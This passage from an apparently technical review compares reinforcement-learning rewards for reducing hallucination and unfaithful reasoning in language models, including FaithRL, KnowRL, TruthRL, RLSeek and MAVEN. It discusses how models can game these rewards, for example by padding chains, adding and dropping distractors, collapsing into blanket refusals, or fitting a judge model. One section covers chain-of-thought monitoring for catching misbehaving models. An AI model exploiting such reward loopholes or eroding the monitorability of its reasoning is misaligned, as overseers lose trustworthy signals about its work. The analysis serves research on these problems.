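| First version of FaithRL | Faithfulness (%) | Accuracy (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 81.01 | 56.81 |
| No resampling | 78.59 | 56.26 |
| No penalty for repeated word sequences | 78.93 | 55.41 |
| No limit on number of sentences | 76.30 | 44.68 |
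| No limit on sentence length | 76.64 | 32.72 |

The length limits mainly protected accuracy. Removing either one lowered faithfulness by at most 5 points but lowered accuracy by 12 or 24 points. As in SCM-GRPO, much of the length term's benefit seems to come from limiting padding that another part of the reward encourages.

The revision suggests that a length limit isn't the only way to do that. After the repetition penalty replaced the limits, accuracy rose from 56.8 to 62.3 and faithfulness fell by about a point, roughly the standard deviation across runs. Other details may have changed between the versions, so this isn't a controlled comparison.

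No run in the table removes only the sentence scores, so we can't tell what they contribute on their own. It is also unclear how much cutting at unfaithful sentences matters. Nie and colleagues tried random cuts, but only to fill groups that had fewer than 16 chains. Filling those groups with new chains written from scratch worked better, with a faithfulness of 79.8% against 76.6%.

The results are sensitive to the size of the repetition penalty. Two other settings gave a faithfulness of 76.8% and 75.3%, both below ordinary GRPO. The 0.2 setting performed best on the same five question sets used for the main results, so those results are probably slightly too high. However, they are averages over five runs, which makes them more reliable than SCM-GRPO's results, which apparently come from single runs.

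During training, FaithRL used an average of 337 tokens per sample on the smallest DeepSeek model, compared with 1,027 for GRPO, and 231 on Qwen3-1.7B, compared with 1,805. A resampled chain reuses the sentences before the cut, so FaithRL's averages probably understate the full length of its chains. GRPO's average on Qwen3-1.7B is close to the limit of 2,048 tokens, so many of its chains may have stopped before reaching an answer. FaithRL's chains were almost certainly shorter, but we can't tell by how much, or whether being shorter made them more faithful.

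### Whether the chain produces the answer

In open-book question answering, the prompt already contains the passage, so the model may read the answer from it without using its reasoning chain. This would explain how the untrained model gave faithful answers 67% of the time after chains that were nearly all flawed. The key-path analysis doesn't rule out this possibility, because it always selects the sentence with the largest effect on the answer, however small that effect is.

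Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) tested the influence of reasoning chains more directly in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*. They measured two properties of Qwen2.5-3B before and after training it with outcome rewards on 40 kinds of puzzle.

The first property, the causal importance of reasoning (CIR), depends on how much the model's answer changes when its chain is cut short. If pₖ is the probability of the model's final answer after the first k tokens of a chain of T tokens, then

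CIR = (1/T) · Σ JSD(pₖ, p_T),

where JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, the same measure of difference that GRPO-R uses. A score near zero means that the model had all but settled on its answer before it began the chain.

The other property is the sufficiency of reasoning. Yu and colleagues deleted the answer from the chain and gave the rest to GPT-4o mini, once with the question and once without. The chain scores 1 if GPT-4o mini gives the same answer both times and 0 otherwise. The test is lenient because a chain can pass with some steps missing.

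Causal importance fell on 19 of the 40 tasks, and sufficiency fell on 17. At the end of training, 18 tasks had a causal importance below 0.1. The model was also trained to answer without reasoning, to test whether the chains helped at all. On tasks where both scores ended below 0.15, the reasoning model was about 5 points less accurate on average than the direct-answer version. On the other tasks, it was 18 points more accurate.

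A low CIR can also mean that the model reached its answer early and then kept writing. If a single sentence raises the probability of "yes" from 50% to 99%, CIR is about 0.03 when that sentence comes a tenth of the way through the chain and 0.25 when it comes nine tenths of the way through (using base-2 logarithms). Rewarding CIR would therefore discourage padding after the decisive sentence but encourage padding before it.

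Yu and colleagues found two ways to raise causal importance and sufficiency. On eight tasks where both scores were close to zero, they fine-tuned the model on 64 example chains from o3-mini before reinforcement learning. Causal importance ended at about 0.4 instead of 0.05, sufficiency at about 0.65 instead of below 0.1, and accuracy also improved. Adding either score to the outcome reward also raised both scores without reducing accuracy. A model could raise its sufficiency score by copying the question into the chain, but the gains remained when Yu and colleagues removed paraphrases of the question.

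These results come from a small model solving puzzles, so they may not carry over to reading a passage. The same checks would be useful for FaithRL, especially training a model to answer without a chain. If FaithRL's chains also have little influence on the answers, a fall in unfaithful sentences would make the chains more accurate but wouldn't explain why the answers improved.

### Readability for safety monitoring

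Some researchers want to read chains to catch models that intend to misbehave, and rewarding how a chain looks could interfere with that. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) warns that training a model to write shorter chains or use valid steps might make the chains a less faithful record of how it reaches its decisions, but notes that supervising the steps could also make models reason more safely. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) reports a loss of this kind in GPT-OSS-120B after training with a length penalty. Another model rated how complete and understandable the chains were, and the average on a set of science questions fell from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4. Such a loss may be small, reversible or worth accepting. When Anwar and colleagues then rewarded chains for being informative about the model's output, they recovered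 56% of the lost score and kept 80% of the reduction in tokens. Their experiment tested a length penalty, so it doesn't show whether checking sentences against evidence, as FaithRL does, causes the same loss.

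## Rewards for supported facts and for declining to answer: KnowRL, TruthRL and FaithRL (2602.03507)

A model that doesn't know when Curie received her first Nobel Prize can't find out by writing a shorter or tidier reasoning chain. Unless it has a source to read, it can only guess or say that it doesn't know. *KnowRL* (Ren, Qiao and colleagues, 2025), *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) and Gui and colleagues' version of FaithRL change the reward so that declining to answer scores better than a wrong answer. KnowRL and FaithRL also check what the chain says.

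### Why guessing pays

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't infer one from other facts. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect a model to hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts right after its initial training.

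Later training could teach the model to say when it doesn't know, but an outcome reward doesn't encourage this. If the model's best guess has probability p of being right, guessing earns p on average and declining earns 0. Even guessing someone's birthday at random, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right, earns more on average than declining.

A three-way reward can change this. Suppose a right answer earns a, declining earns b and a wrong answer costs c. Guessing then earns p·a − (1 − p)·c on average, which is more than b only if

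p > (b + c) / (a + c).

TruthRL gives +1 for a correct answer, 0 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer, so answering has a higher expected reward than declining when the model's confidence is above 50%. KnowRL gives +2, +1 and −1 for the same outcomes, which raises the threshold to 67%. GRPO doesn't change these thresholds, because it rescales every reward in a group in the same way. But a model that always declines may never learn to answer, because all its responses in a group get the same reward and GRPO learns only from differences between them.

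The threshold predicts the direction of training better than it predicts where training ends. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) gives a reward of 1 for a right answer or an admission of uncertainty, and 0 for a wrong answer. Declining is then always the safest choice, yet the trained Qwen3-8B declined only 55.2% of questions on PopQA, a test of factual recall. Its accuracy on the questions it did answer rose from 22.3% to 40.2%, so it was mostly declining questions it would have got wrong. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that adjusting the size of the reward for declining directly controls the trade-off between accuracy and wrong answers.

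### KnowRL: checking claims against Wikipedia

Ren and colleagues took factual questions from three existing datasets and matched each one with Wikipedia articles about the people or things it names. During training, GPT-4o mini splits each chain into atomic facts, which are statements containing a single piece of information, and checks each fact against the most relevant passages. The reward is

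R = r_format + r_correct + r_fact.

The format term is +1 if the output has the required layout and −1 if it doesn't. The correctness term is +2 for a right answer, +1 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer. The fact term is the share of the chain's atomic facts that Wikipedia supports, or 0 if the chain contains no atomic facts.

Here is how four chains for the Curie question would score, counting only the two dates as atomic facts.

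| Chain | Format | Correctness | Facts | Total | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both dates true, right answer | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 | +0.93 |
| False prize date, right answer | 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 3.5 | +0.56 |
| Tower date only, declines | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | +0.19 |
| False prize date, wrong answer | 1 | −1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1.67 |

KnowRL correctly scores the true date higher than the false one. But it gives the whole chain one advantage, so it still reinforces the false date in the second chain, whereas FSPO's sentence-level signs would penalise that date. The lucky guess also scores higher than the honest refusal.

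#### Fewer wrong answers, but no more right ones

Ren and colleagues trained two 7-billion-parameter reasoning models and tested them on 300 questions from each of SimpleQA and its Chinese counterpart. They also trained a 14-billion-parameter model. The table shows their results before and after training, converted from percentages to numbers of questions.

| Model and test | Wrong | Declined | Right |
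|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 7B, SimpleQA | 234 → 173 | 61 → 122 | 5 → 5 |
| Skywork 7B, SimpleQA | 229 → 181 | 64 → 113 | 7 → 6 |
| DeepSeek 7B, Chinese | 205 → 175 | 77 → 105 | 18 → 20 |
| Skywork 7B, Chinese | 201 → 157 | 72 → 121 | 27 → 22 |
| DeepSeek 14B, SimpleQA | 249 → 205 | 40 → 79 | 11 → 16 |

The first row shows the main result in the abstract, a 20.3-point drop in wrong answers. The model gave 61 fewer wrong answers and declined 61 more questions. Across the four rows for the 7B models, wrong answers fell by 183 and right answers by 4. Only the 14B model gained a noticeable number of right answers, and most of its drop in wrong answers still came from declining more questions.

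The SimpleQA results can't establish that the refusals show the model learning the limits of its knowledge, as Ren and colleagues interpret them. The DeepSeek 7B model had been right on only 5 of the 239 questions it answered, so if it had declined 61 of them at random, it would have lost about one right answer. It lost none, which is hardly different.

Training didn't seem to damage reasoning. On GPQA, the Skywork model gained 5 points and the DeepSeek model lost 4, but both improved when Ren and colleagues averaged five answers per question. Both also improved on the small AIME 2025 test.

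#### The refusal score did most of the work

The ablations on the DeepSeek 7B model separate the fact check from the score for declining. All figures are percentages of questions.

| Reward terms | SimpleQA, wrong | SimpleQA, declined | Chinese, wrong | Chinese, declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format | 74.0 | 24.0 | 74.3 | 20.0 |
| Format and facts | 80.7 | 17.3 | 75.3 | 17.3 |
| Format and correctness | 60.7 | 37.3 | 41.0 | 55.0 |
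| All three (KnowRL) | 57.7 | 40.7 | 58.3 | 35.0 |
| KnowRL, but −1 for declining | 78.7 | 20.3 | 84.3 | 8.7 |

Without a score for the answer, the fact check increased the number of wrong answers. Adding the fact check to the other two reward terms cut wrong answers by 3 percentage points on SimpleQA, or nine questions, but raised them by 17 points on the Chinese test. The benefit disappeared when declining was penalized as heavily as a wrong answer. Ren and colleagues also trained the same model with TruthRL's reward, which has no fact check. The resulting model gave wrong answers to 61.0% of SimpleQA questions, close to KnowRL's 57.7%.

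The fact check may still have improved the chains. The share of supported facts rose during training, but GPT-4o mini was used both to compute the reward and to measure this share. The chains also became much shorter, although KnowRL has no length term. Ren and colleagues attribute this to brief refusals replacing long, partly invented chains.

#### An independent reproduction

Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, tested the trained model the KnowRL team released. It declined to answer 93.0% of 500 SimpleQA questions, up from 10.2% before training. Its right answers fell from 9 to 2 and its wrong answers from 440 to 33. The published score still rose from 2.00% to 5.71% because it counts only the questions the model answers.

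Someone who would rather hear "I don't know" than a falsehood might well prefer the trained model, which gave over 400 fewer wrong answers and only seven fewer right ones, although training did not add to its knowledge. Declining this often is roughly what the reward encourages, since a model that is right 2% of the time is far below the 67% threshold.

The outcome also depended heavily on training details. KnowRL begins with fine-tuning on example reasoning chains. When Amatya and colleagues skipped that stage, or used the learning rate in the released code, refusals reached 97–100% by the end of training. With the fine-tuning and the lower learning rate reported in the KnowRL paper, the model declined only 0.2% of the time. The fine-tuning had already made refusals rare, so few groups would have contained one for GRPO to reinforce. Amatya and colleagues also found that a formatting error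 in the code kept part of the chain from the fact checker, so two fifths of responses had no facts to check. Fixing the error didn't prevent the collapse into refusals.

Finally, they trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with KnowRL and found no significant change on SimpleQA or TruthfulQA. Before this training, the model already declined to answer 81% of the SimpleQA questions. They trained each method only once, and with less computation than in the original papers, so they could have missed a small benefit.

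### TruthRL: a three-way reward without a fact check

TruthRL scores only the answer, giving +1 if it is right, 0 if the model declines and −1 if it is wrong. Wei and colleagues compared this with a binary reward that also gives −1 for declining. If a group consists of one refusal and one wrong answer, the binary reward gives both an advantage of zero, while TruthRL's reward gives the refusal an advantage of +1 and the wrong answer an advantage of −1.

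The main result is for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on CRAG, a factual question-answering test, with retrieved documents provided. The hallucination rate fell from 43.5% to 19.4%, while correct answers rose from 48.8% to 56.6% and refusals from 7.7% to 24.0%. About two thirds of the drop in hallucinations therefore came from the model declining to answer more often.

The averages over four tests show what the reward for declining contributes, because the two trained versions differ only in that respect.

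| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Right (%) | Wrong (%) | Declined (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| With documents, untrained | 37.7 | 54.1 | 8.2 |
| With documents, right-or-wrong reward | 52.2 | 47.7 | 0.1 |
| With documents, TruthRL | 44.4 | 18.8 | 36.8 |
| From memory, untrained | 32.1 | 53.1 | 14.8 |
| From memory, right-or-wrong reward | 36.7 | 63.3 | 0.0 |
| From memory, TruthRL | 31.0 | 20.5 | 48.5 |

With documents, the three-way reward lowered the share of wrong answers by 28.9 points and the share of right answers by 7.8 points, compared with the right-or-wrong reward. The refusals were far from random, since TruthRL was right on 70% of the questions it answered and the right-or-wrong version on 52%. Without documents, training with the right-or-wrong reward increased hallucination, as the guessing argument predicts.

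### FaithRL (Gui et al.): supported steps and a sliding penalty

Gui and colleagues gave the model documents and multi-hop questions, some of which were unanswerable because a necessary document was missing. The correct answer to those was "I don't know." Declining an answerable question counted as a miss, and any other wrong answer counted as a hallucination.

FaithRL aims to maximise the probability of a faithful chain, defined as one that uses exactly the evidence the question requires. The paper claims that this avoids both overconfidence and excessive refusal, and compares it with two simpler objectives on answerable questions. A model trained only to maximise right answers learns never to decline, because even a guess is more likely to be right than a refusal. If the aim is only to minimise hallucination, the model learns to decline everything, because declining carries no risk. The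 paper argues that with the faithfulness objective, answering is rewarded only when the model can find the evidence, so the refusal rate reflects the model's ability.

This last claim doesn't follow from their proof. On an answerable question, declining gets no reward under the faithfulness objective, while an attempt has some chance of being faithful. The reasoning they apply to right answers then implies that the model should learn never to decline. If an attempt has no chance of being faithful, guessing and declining both get no reward, so the objective doesn't discourage guessing.

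The connection between faithful chains and right answers also depends on two assumptions. The first is that a chain which uses all the required evidence reaches the right answer. This held for 72.9% of such chains before training and 91.2% afterwards. The second is that a chain which uses only the required evidence doesn't hallucinate. This held for 89.5% of such chains before training and 96.1% afterwards, so 10.5% and 3.9% of them hallucinated, compared with 16.3% and 5.9% of all chains on the test questions. If the two sets of questions are similar, chains that used only the required evidence hallucinated about a third less often.

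#### The reward and the step weights

The reward used in training does penalise guessing. A right answer scores y₀, declining an answerable question (a miss) scores 0 and a hallucination scores −x₀, where x₀ is the model's rate of right answers before training and y₀ is its rate of hallucinations. On an answerable question, answering has a higher expected reward than declining if the probability of being right is above x₀ / (x₀ + y₀). This threshold is higher for models that start out more reliable. Using the test-set rates, it is 78% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 62% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In practice it is higher still, because the model can't be sure that a question is answerable, and declining an unanswerable one scores y₀.

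A larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, then checks each sentence of the chain against the required evidence. Training reinforces only the supported sentences when the chain's advantage is positive, and penalises only the unsupported ones when it is negative. The false date in a Curie chain with the right answer would therefore be neither reinforced nor penalised.

Quoting an irrelevant passage would help the model under SCM-GRPO's node count, but it doesn't help here because the checker receives only the evidence that the question requires. The drawback is that somebody has to supply that evidence. Gui and colleagues trained on MuSiQue, a dataset that already breaks each question into simpler ones with answers.

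#### Results with answerable and unanswerable questions

Averaged over three tests and two models, FaithRL hallucinated 4.7 points less than GRPO and TruthRL and answered correctly 1.6 points more often. These figures combine two kinds of question on which declining to answer has opposite effects. The table shows results for each kind separately, averaged over the three tests.

| Model and training | Answerable, right (%) | Answerable, wrong (%) | Answerable, declined (%) | Unanswerable, wrong (%) |
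|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, untrained | 49.3 | 18.7 | 32.0 | 13.7 |
| Qwen, GRPO | 78.2 | 16.2 | 5.5 | 12.5 |
| Qwen, TruthRL | 73.3 | 9.7 | 17.1 | 8.9 |
| Qwen, FaithRL | 70.7 | 8.7 | 20.7 | 5.9 |
| Llama, untrained | 56.2 | 29.1 | 14.7 | 31.6 |
| Llama, GRPO | 80.2 | 13.3 | 6.6 | 18.9 |
| Llama, TruthRL | 78.8 | 9.7 | 11.6 | 16.5 |
| Llama, FaithRL | 77.0 | 11.3 | 11.8 | 8.3 |

The entire drop in hallucination compared with GRPO came from declining more often. On answerable questions, Qwen's right and wrong answers each fell by 7.6 points, while Llama's right answers fell more than its wrong ones. On unanswerable questions, declining is the only way to avoid a hallucination, so the extra refusals there were correct and kept overall accuracy up.

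After FaithRL training, both models gave many more right answers and declined fewer answerable questions than the untrained models, so training didn't make them refuse excessively. But ordinary GRPO achieved most of the gain in right answers.

The ablation on Qwen shows how much the step check added.

| Training | Right (%) | Hallucinated (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 82.8 | 14.4 |
| With the three-way reward | 79.8 | 8.8 |
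| With the step weights | 77.8 | 12.0 |
| With both (FaithRL) | 82.4 | 7.3 |

The three-way reward alone reduced hallucination by 5.6 points. Adding the step weights reduced it by another 1.5 points, for a total of 7.1, and recovered 2.6 points of accuracy. The step weights therefore helped accuracy more than they reduced hallucination.

Its clearest effect was on the reasoning chains. The share of supported steps rose from 51.4% to 82.5% during training, but hardly changed under GRPO or TruthRL. So rewarding a model for declining to answer doesn't seem to improve the steps by itself. But the same Llama-3.3-70B model judged the steps and supplied the training signal, so some of the gain may come from fitting that model's judgments.

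#### What hallucination means in mathematics

Gui and colleagues also tested FaithRL on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, and MATH-500, without training on either. They report accuracy 10.8 points higher than GRPO's and a hallucination rate 8.4 points lower, averaged over the two tests. But they count any wrong answer other than "I don't know" as a hallucination, including arithmetic mistakes.

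| Test | Training | Right | Declined | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (1,319 problems) | GRPO | 954 | 16 | 349 |
| GSM8K | FaithRL | 1,146 | 12 | 161 |
| MATH-500 (500 problems) | GRPO | 233 | 31 | 236 |
| MATH-500 | FaithRL | 268 | 8 | 224 |

FaithRL declined fewer problems than GRPO on both tests, so refusals can't explain these falls. The model solved more problems, which is good but isn't separate evidence that it invented fewer facts.

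It is also unclear whether FaithRL improved the model's mathematics or only harmed it less than GRPO did, because the comparison leaves out the untrained model. Li and Ng measured 51.6% on MATH-500 for the untrained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which is probably the model used here. FaithRL's 53.6% is only slightly higher, and GRPO's 46.6% is lower, but this comparison is rough because the two groups may have used different prompts.

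The mathematics chains also became shorter, although FaithRL has no length reward. On MATH-500 they averaged 4.2 steps, 2.0 of them unsupported, compared with 6.4 steps and 3.5 unsupported under GRPO. The judge compared each step with a reference solution, so it may have marked some valid steps as unsupported when the model solved a problem another way.

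## Rewards for quoting the source: RLSeek, Trading-R1 and evidence-state rewards

Most of the step checks described so far depend on another model's judgment, and SCM-GRPO relies on the labels the model gives its own nodes. If a model has to quote its source, a simple program can check part of the grounding by searching the source for the quoted words. This search doesn't show whether the words support what the model writes next.

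### RLSeek: penalising missing and inexact quotes

In *RLSeek*, Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained models to find hallucinations in text written by other models. The trained model reads a source and a text based on it, such as a summary, and lists the parts of the text that the source contradicts or doesn't support. The main results therefore measure how well a model detects hallucinations, not how often it hallucinates.

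They first examined a detector's mistakes during reinforcement learning. Another model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, judged whether each chain contained any quotes from the source, and it matched the majority of three human annotators on 96 of 100 chains. Chains without quotes were about 20 percentage points more common among the worst predictions, those with no correct overlap with the annotators' markings. This gap lasted throughout training.

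The gap doesn't show that failing to quote causes mistakes. When a summary contains an invented detail, the source may have no obvious sentence to quote, and the detail may also be harder to spot.

RLSeek tells the model to quote the shortest relevant evidence in each checking step before it reaches a verdict. The reward is the F1 score of the marked text (or 1 if the model correctly marks nothing) minus a penalty. The penalty is 0.5 if any step has no quote or an empty one. Otherwise it is the average over all quotes of

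1 − (longest unbroken stretch that also appears in the source) / (length of the quote).

An exact quote therefore costs nothing. But the formula measures copying, and a small change can matter a great deal. The passage for the Curie question reads "Marie Curie received the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1903." If the model quotes this sentence with the date changed to 1911, 53 of the quote's 55 characters still match, and the penalty is only 0.04. The accurate paraphrase "Curie won the physics prize in 1903" has a penalty of 0.77, which is more than the penalty for quoting nothing. (Even 0.04 can matter under GRPO when the answers in a group are otherwise equal.)

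The table shows results for the 7-billion-parameter model on RAGTruth, a set of summaries, answers and short articles in which annotators marked the hallucinations. Precision is the share of the text the model marked that annotators also marked, and recall is the share of the text annotators marked that the model found. CAPO is an earlier variant of GRPO that gives less weight to texts without hallucinations.

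| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, ordinary prompt | 26.2 | 12.3 | 16.2 |
| Untrained, told to quote | 26.0 | 14.8 | 18.8 |
| GRPO | 64.9 | 47.3 | 54.4 |
| GRPO, told to quote, no penalty | 63.8 | 48.4 | 54.9 |
| CAPO | 62.9 | 51.2 | 56.1 |
| RLSeek | 65.0 | 52.1 | 57.5 |

Telling the model to quote added only half a point to GRPO's F1, while the penalty added another 2.6 points, mostly by raising recall. The gain from the penalty is better evidence for quoting than the analysis of mistakes, because the two runs differ only in the penalty. The average overlap between the model's quotes and the source stayed near 100% with the penalty but fell to 50–60% without it, as the model began to paraphrase.

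The lead over CAPO is small. Huang and colleagues report relative gains of up to 2.5% for the 7B model and 3.1% for a 14B model, or 1.4 and 1.8 points of F1. They give one score per method, so we can't tell how much of the lead is chance. The 7B model missed about 168 of the 943 texts that contained hallucinations, compared with 190 for CAPO. It also raised slightly fewer false alarms.

The chains themselves clearly contain fewer inexact quotes. Training rewarded the same overlap score used to measure this, but that matters less than it did for FSPO because text matching involves no faulty judge that a model could exploit. Nothing checks the explanation after each quote, so this result covers only part of the chain.

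### Trading-R1: rewarding the format of a quote

Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2025) also reward quotes in *Trading-R1*, but without checking them against the source. They trained Qwen3-4B to read 20,000–30,000 tokens of prices, news and company accounts, write an investment thesis, and finish with one of five recommendations from "strong sell" to "strong buy".

Unlike most of the researchers in this report, they wanted longer reasoning. Small models tended to stick to the same decision, and GRPO can't learn from a group of identical decisions. Longer chains produced more variety, but they also made the small model less faithful to its long input. Xiao and colleagues therefore added a reward for bullet points that give an opinion, a quote and a source. Each bullet point scores

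0.4 · (opinion score) + 0.35 · (has a quote) + 0.25 · (has a source).

The opinion score is 1 if the opinion has 15 to 90 words and the bullet point has both a quote and a source. Longer opinions lose 0.02 per extra word, down to a minimum of 0.5, and opinions without a full citation score at most 0.3. The reward also favours four to seven bullet points per section. According to the text, the length limits also cover quotes and sources, but the formula applies them only to the opinion.

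A program counts a bullet point as having a quote if it contains italic text, and as having a source if it contains text formatted as code, so an invented sentence in italics gets the same reward as a real quote.

The paper's sample output, a thesis on Microsoft, shows the problem. One supposed quote says the stock's 50-day average price, $388.54, is now above its 200-day average, $411.72, and calls this a "golden cross", a sign of a rising market, when the 50-day average is actually lower. Another quote includes a debt-to-equity ratio of 0.19, which the model had calculated earlier in its chain.

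The paper gives no evidence that hallucination fell. Its tests measure trading results, such as returns and how often the model correctly predicted price direction, over three months in 2024. No run omits the evidence reward, so its effect on the trading results is also unknown. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that hallucinations persist, especially in small models with long, noisy inputs, and they recommend the model for research support rather than high-stakes decisions.

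Trading-R0, the predecessor to Trading-R1, combined rewards for format and for trading decisions from the start, and one part of the format reward counted pairs of quotation marks. The model learned to write short, repetitive reasoning chains with boilerplate sections. Some had clean headings and balanced lengths but nonsensical analysis, or none. Trading-R1 loosened the format rules and introduced the rewards in stages, which made training more stable, but the rewards still did not check the content of the quotes.

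### MAVEN: rewarding changes to the evidence

Gao and Marttinen (2026), in *MAVEN*, reward a model for how it builds up its evidence while answering questions about long documents. The model keeps a list of evidence and can add a numbered passage, drop one, link two or give its answer. A separate model that isn't being trained, the verifier, estimates how much the list helps. If ℓ(E) is the verifier's average loss on the correct answer when it has evidence E, the value of the evidence is

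V(E) = (ℓ(none) − ℓ(E)) / ℓ(none).

The value is 0 for an empty list and rises towards 1 as the correct answer becomes more predictable. Misleading evidence can make it negative. The four rewards are:

- **Add:** 0.6 times the immediate change in V, plus 0.4 times the amount V would fall if the passage were missing from the final list. The second part is never negative, and is 0 for passages that the model later drops.
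- **Drop:** the change in V after removing the passage.
- **Link:** the extra value that two passages have together, V(F) − V(F without i) − V(F without j) + V(F without both), where F is the final list. Negative values count as 0.
- **Answer:** 1 if the final answer contains the correct one, and 0 otherwise.

The immediate changes are limited to between −0.3 and +0.3.

Suppose the question is how many years passed between the opening of the Eiffel Tower and Curie's first Nobel Prize. The answer is 14. Passage A gives the tower's opening date, B gives her 1903 prize in physics, and C gives her second prize, in chemistry, in 1911. The values in this example are invented. A and B are each worth 0.05 on their own.

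| Action | V before → after | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Add A | 0 → 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Add C | 0.05 → −0.10 | −0.09 |
| Drop C | −0.10 → 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Add B | 0.05 → 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Link A and B | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Answer "14" | 0.60 | 1 |

Passage A hardly helps when the model adds it, but it receives credit afterwards because the answer needs both dates. Adding C and then dropping it yields a total reward of 0.06, so a model could in principle increase its reward by adding distractors and dropping them again. A low weight on dropping and a limit of three drops per chain reduce this incentive.

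MAVEN compares each action only with actions of the same type in the group. It applies the weights (0.5 for adding, 0.2 for dropping, 0.3 for linking and 1 for answering) after dividing by the standard deviation, so the division doesn't cancel them as it can cancel a bonus's weight in ordinary GRPO.

The main results are accuracies on LongBench v2, a test of questions about long documents. The evidence-matching baseline rewards the model for a correct answer and for overlap between its final evidence and the passages known to be necessary.

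| Model | Untrained | Outcome reward | Outcome and evidence matching | MAVEN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.9 | 32.0 | 33.0 | 36.6 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 38.0 | 38.8 | 40.1 | 43.5 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 43.7 | 43.5 | 44.6 | 48.8 |

MAVEN gained three to four points over evidence matching in every case. On 150 separate questions, the trained Qwen2.5-14B's final lists contained over 85% of the necessary passages and fewer distractors than the baselines' lists. Removing the add reward reduced accuracy most, and removing the drop reward left the most distractors in the list. These results are good signs that the model learned to select evidence, but Gao and Marttinen report no hallucination rate and warn that the chains are not guaranteed to be faithful explanations.

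The program also checks less than it would with real quotes. The paper describes the evidence as quoted or referenced text, but the training prompt calls for a passage number and a brief summary. The program can reject a passage number that doesn't exist, but it can't detect a false summary. The paper doesn't make clear whether the verifier reads these summaries or the original passages. If it reads the summaries, the model could raise V by writing the answer into one.

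### When a real quote doesn't support the claim

Suppose the passage for the original Curie question also contains the sentence "In 1911 she received the Nobel Prize in Chemistry." The question is again whether the tower was already standing when Curie received her first Nobel Prize, and the model writes:

1. "The Eiffel Tower opened in 1889." The tower therefore dates from 1889.
2. "In 1911 she received the Nobel Prize in Chemistry." Her first prize was therefore in 1911, and the tower was already standing.

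Both quotes are exact and the answer, yes, is correct, but the second inference is false. RLSeek's penalty would be zero. Trading-R1's reward would give full marks for the quotes and sources if the formatting were right. MAVEN's verifier would probably assign "yes" about the same probability with the 1911 passage as with the 1903 one, so it would reward adding either. The source contains a sentence that refutes the inference, but the model didn't quote it, so a program that checks only the quotes would miss it.

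In *GenProve*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a model that links each sentence of its answer to sentences in the source and labels each link as a quotation, a compression or an inference. A reward compares the links and labels with an expert-checked reference. They found that models handle quotation well but struggle with inference, where matching text against the source is least useful.

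Guan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Augmented Policy Optimization with Reward Co-Evolution for Long-Context Reasoning*, trained models to quote evidence before reasoning and used a reward model to score how useful the quotes were. They then took 100 questions that both their model and one trained with ordinary GRPO had answered correctly. Three annotators, who didn't know which model had written what, judged whether the quoted evidence alone was enough to support the answer. They judged it sufficient in 97.3% of cases for the model trained with the evidence reward and 92.6% for the GRPO model.

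Since every answer was correct, the difference can't come from one model answering more questions correctly. It is only about five questions in 100, so it may be partly chance. The weight given to evidence in the reward also affected accuracy, which averaged 63.1% across eight tests at a weight of 0.3 but 59.2% at 0.5, no better than with ordinary GRPO.

A model can also include real quotes that add nothing, like the true but empty sentences in *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps*. RLSeek doesn't directly reward extra quotes, but it averages the penalty across quotes, so adding nine exact quotes would reduce the penalty for one bad paraphrase from 0.77 to 0.08. Its formula also requires a quote in every step, so a step that only compares two dates would have to repeat an earlier quote. In practice, the model settled on four or five quotes per text, and a language model judged about 96% of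 them relevant to the claim being checked.

Shin and Kim (2026), in *GLoC-EHR*, designed a reward to discourage listing excessive evidence. Their model must list findings from a hospital patient's record before it predicts outcomes. A program matches each finding to the record and checks that details such as negation agree, so "no fever" can't count as "fever". A supported finding earns 1 minus the share of training records that contain it. Repeated and unsupported findings earn nothing. The program adds up the credits and divides the total by the number of findings listed, or by 4 if the model lists fewer than 4.

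For example, four supported findings that appear in 10%, 20%, 30% and 90% of records earn 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.1, for an average of 0.63. Repeating one of them lowers the average to 0.50, and instead adding a routine test that appears in 95% of records lowers it to 0.51. The reward also includes a penalty for excessive length.

This reward, together with a training term that favours findings informative about the outcome, reduced unsupported evidence while leaving predictions about equally accurate. But Shin and Kim note that a finding can be in the record without being the reason for the model's answer. In their tests, the part of the model that supplies individual events from the record affected which findings the model cited but had no detectable effect on its answers.

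## Long answers: when fewer errors means fewer facts

Shin and Kim's reward discourages a model from listing one safe finding and stopping. Rewards for long answers need a similar safeguard. Most questions in the previous sections can be answered in a few words, but a biography or a medical explanation can contain dozens of claims, and a model can reduce its errors by making fewer of them.

### Precision and recall

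Factual precision is the share of an answer's claims that are true. To measure it, a program splits the answer into claims and a language model checks each one against search results or a reference text. The score is therefore the share of claims that the evidence supports. Factual recall is the share of the facts needed for a full answer that the answer contains.

Suppose a full answer needs 30 facts. A short answer makes 10 claims, 9 of them true, and a long answer makes 36 claims, 27 of them true. All the true claims are among the 30 facts.

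| | Short answer | Long answer |
|---|---|---|
| True claims | 9 of 10 | 27 of 36 |
| Precision | 90% | 75% |
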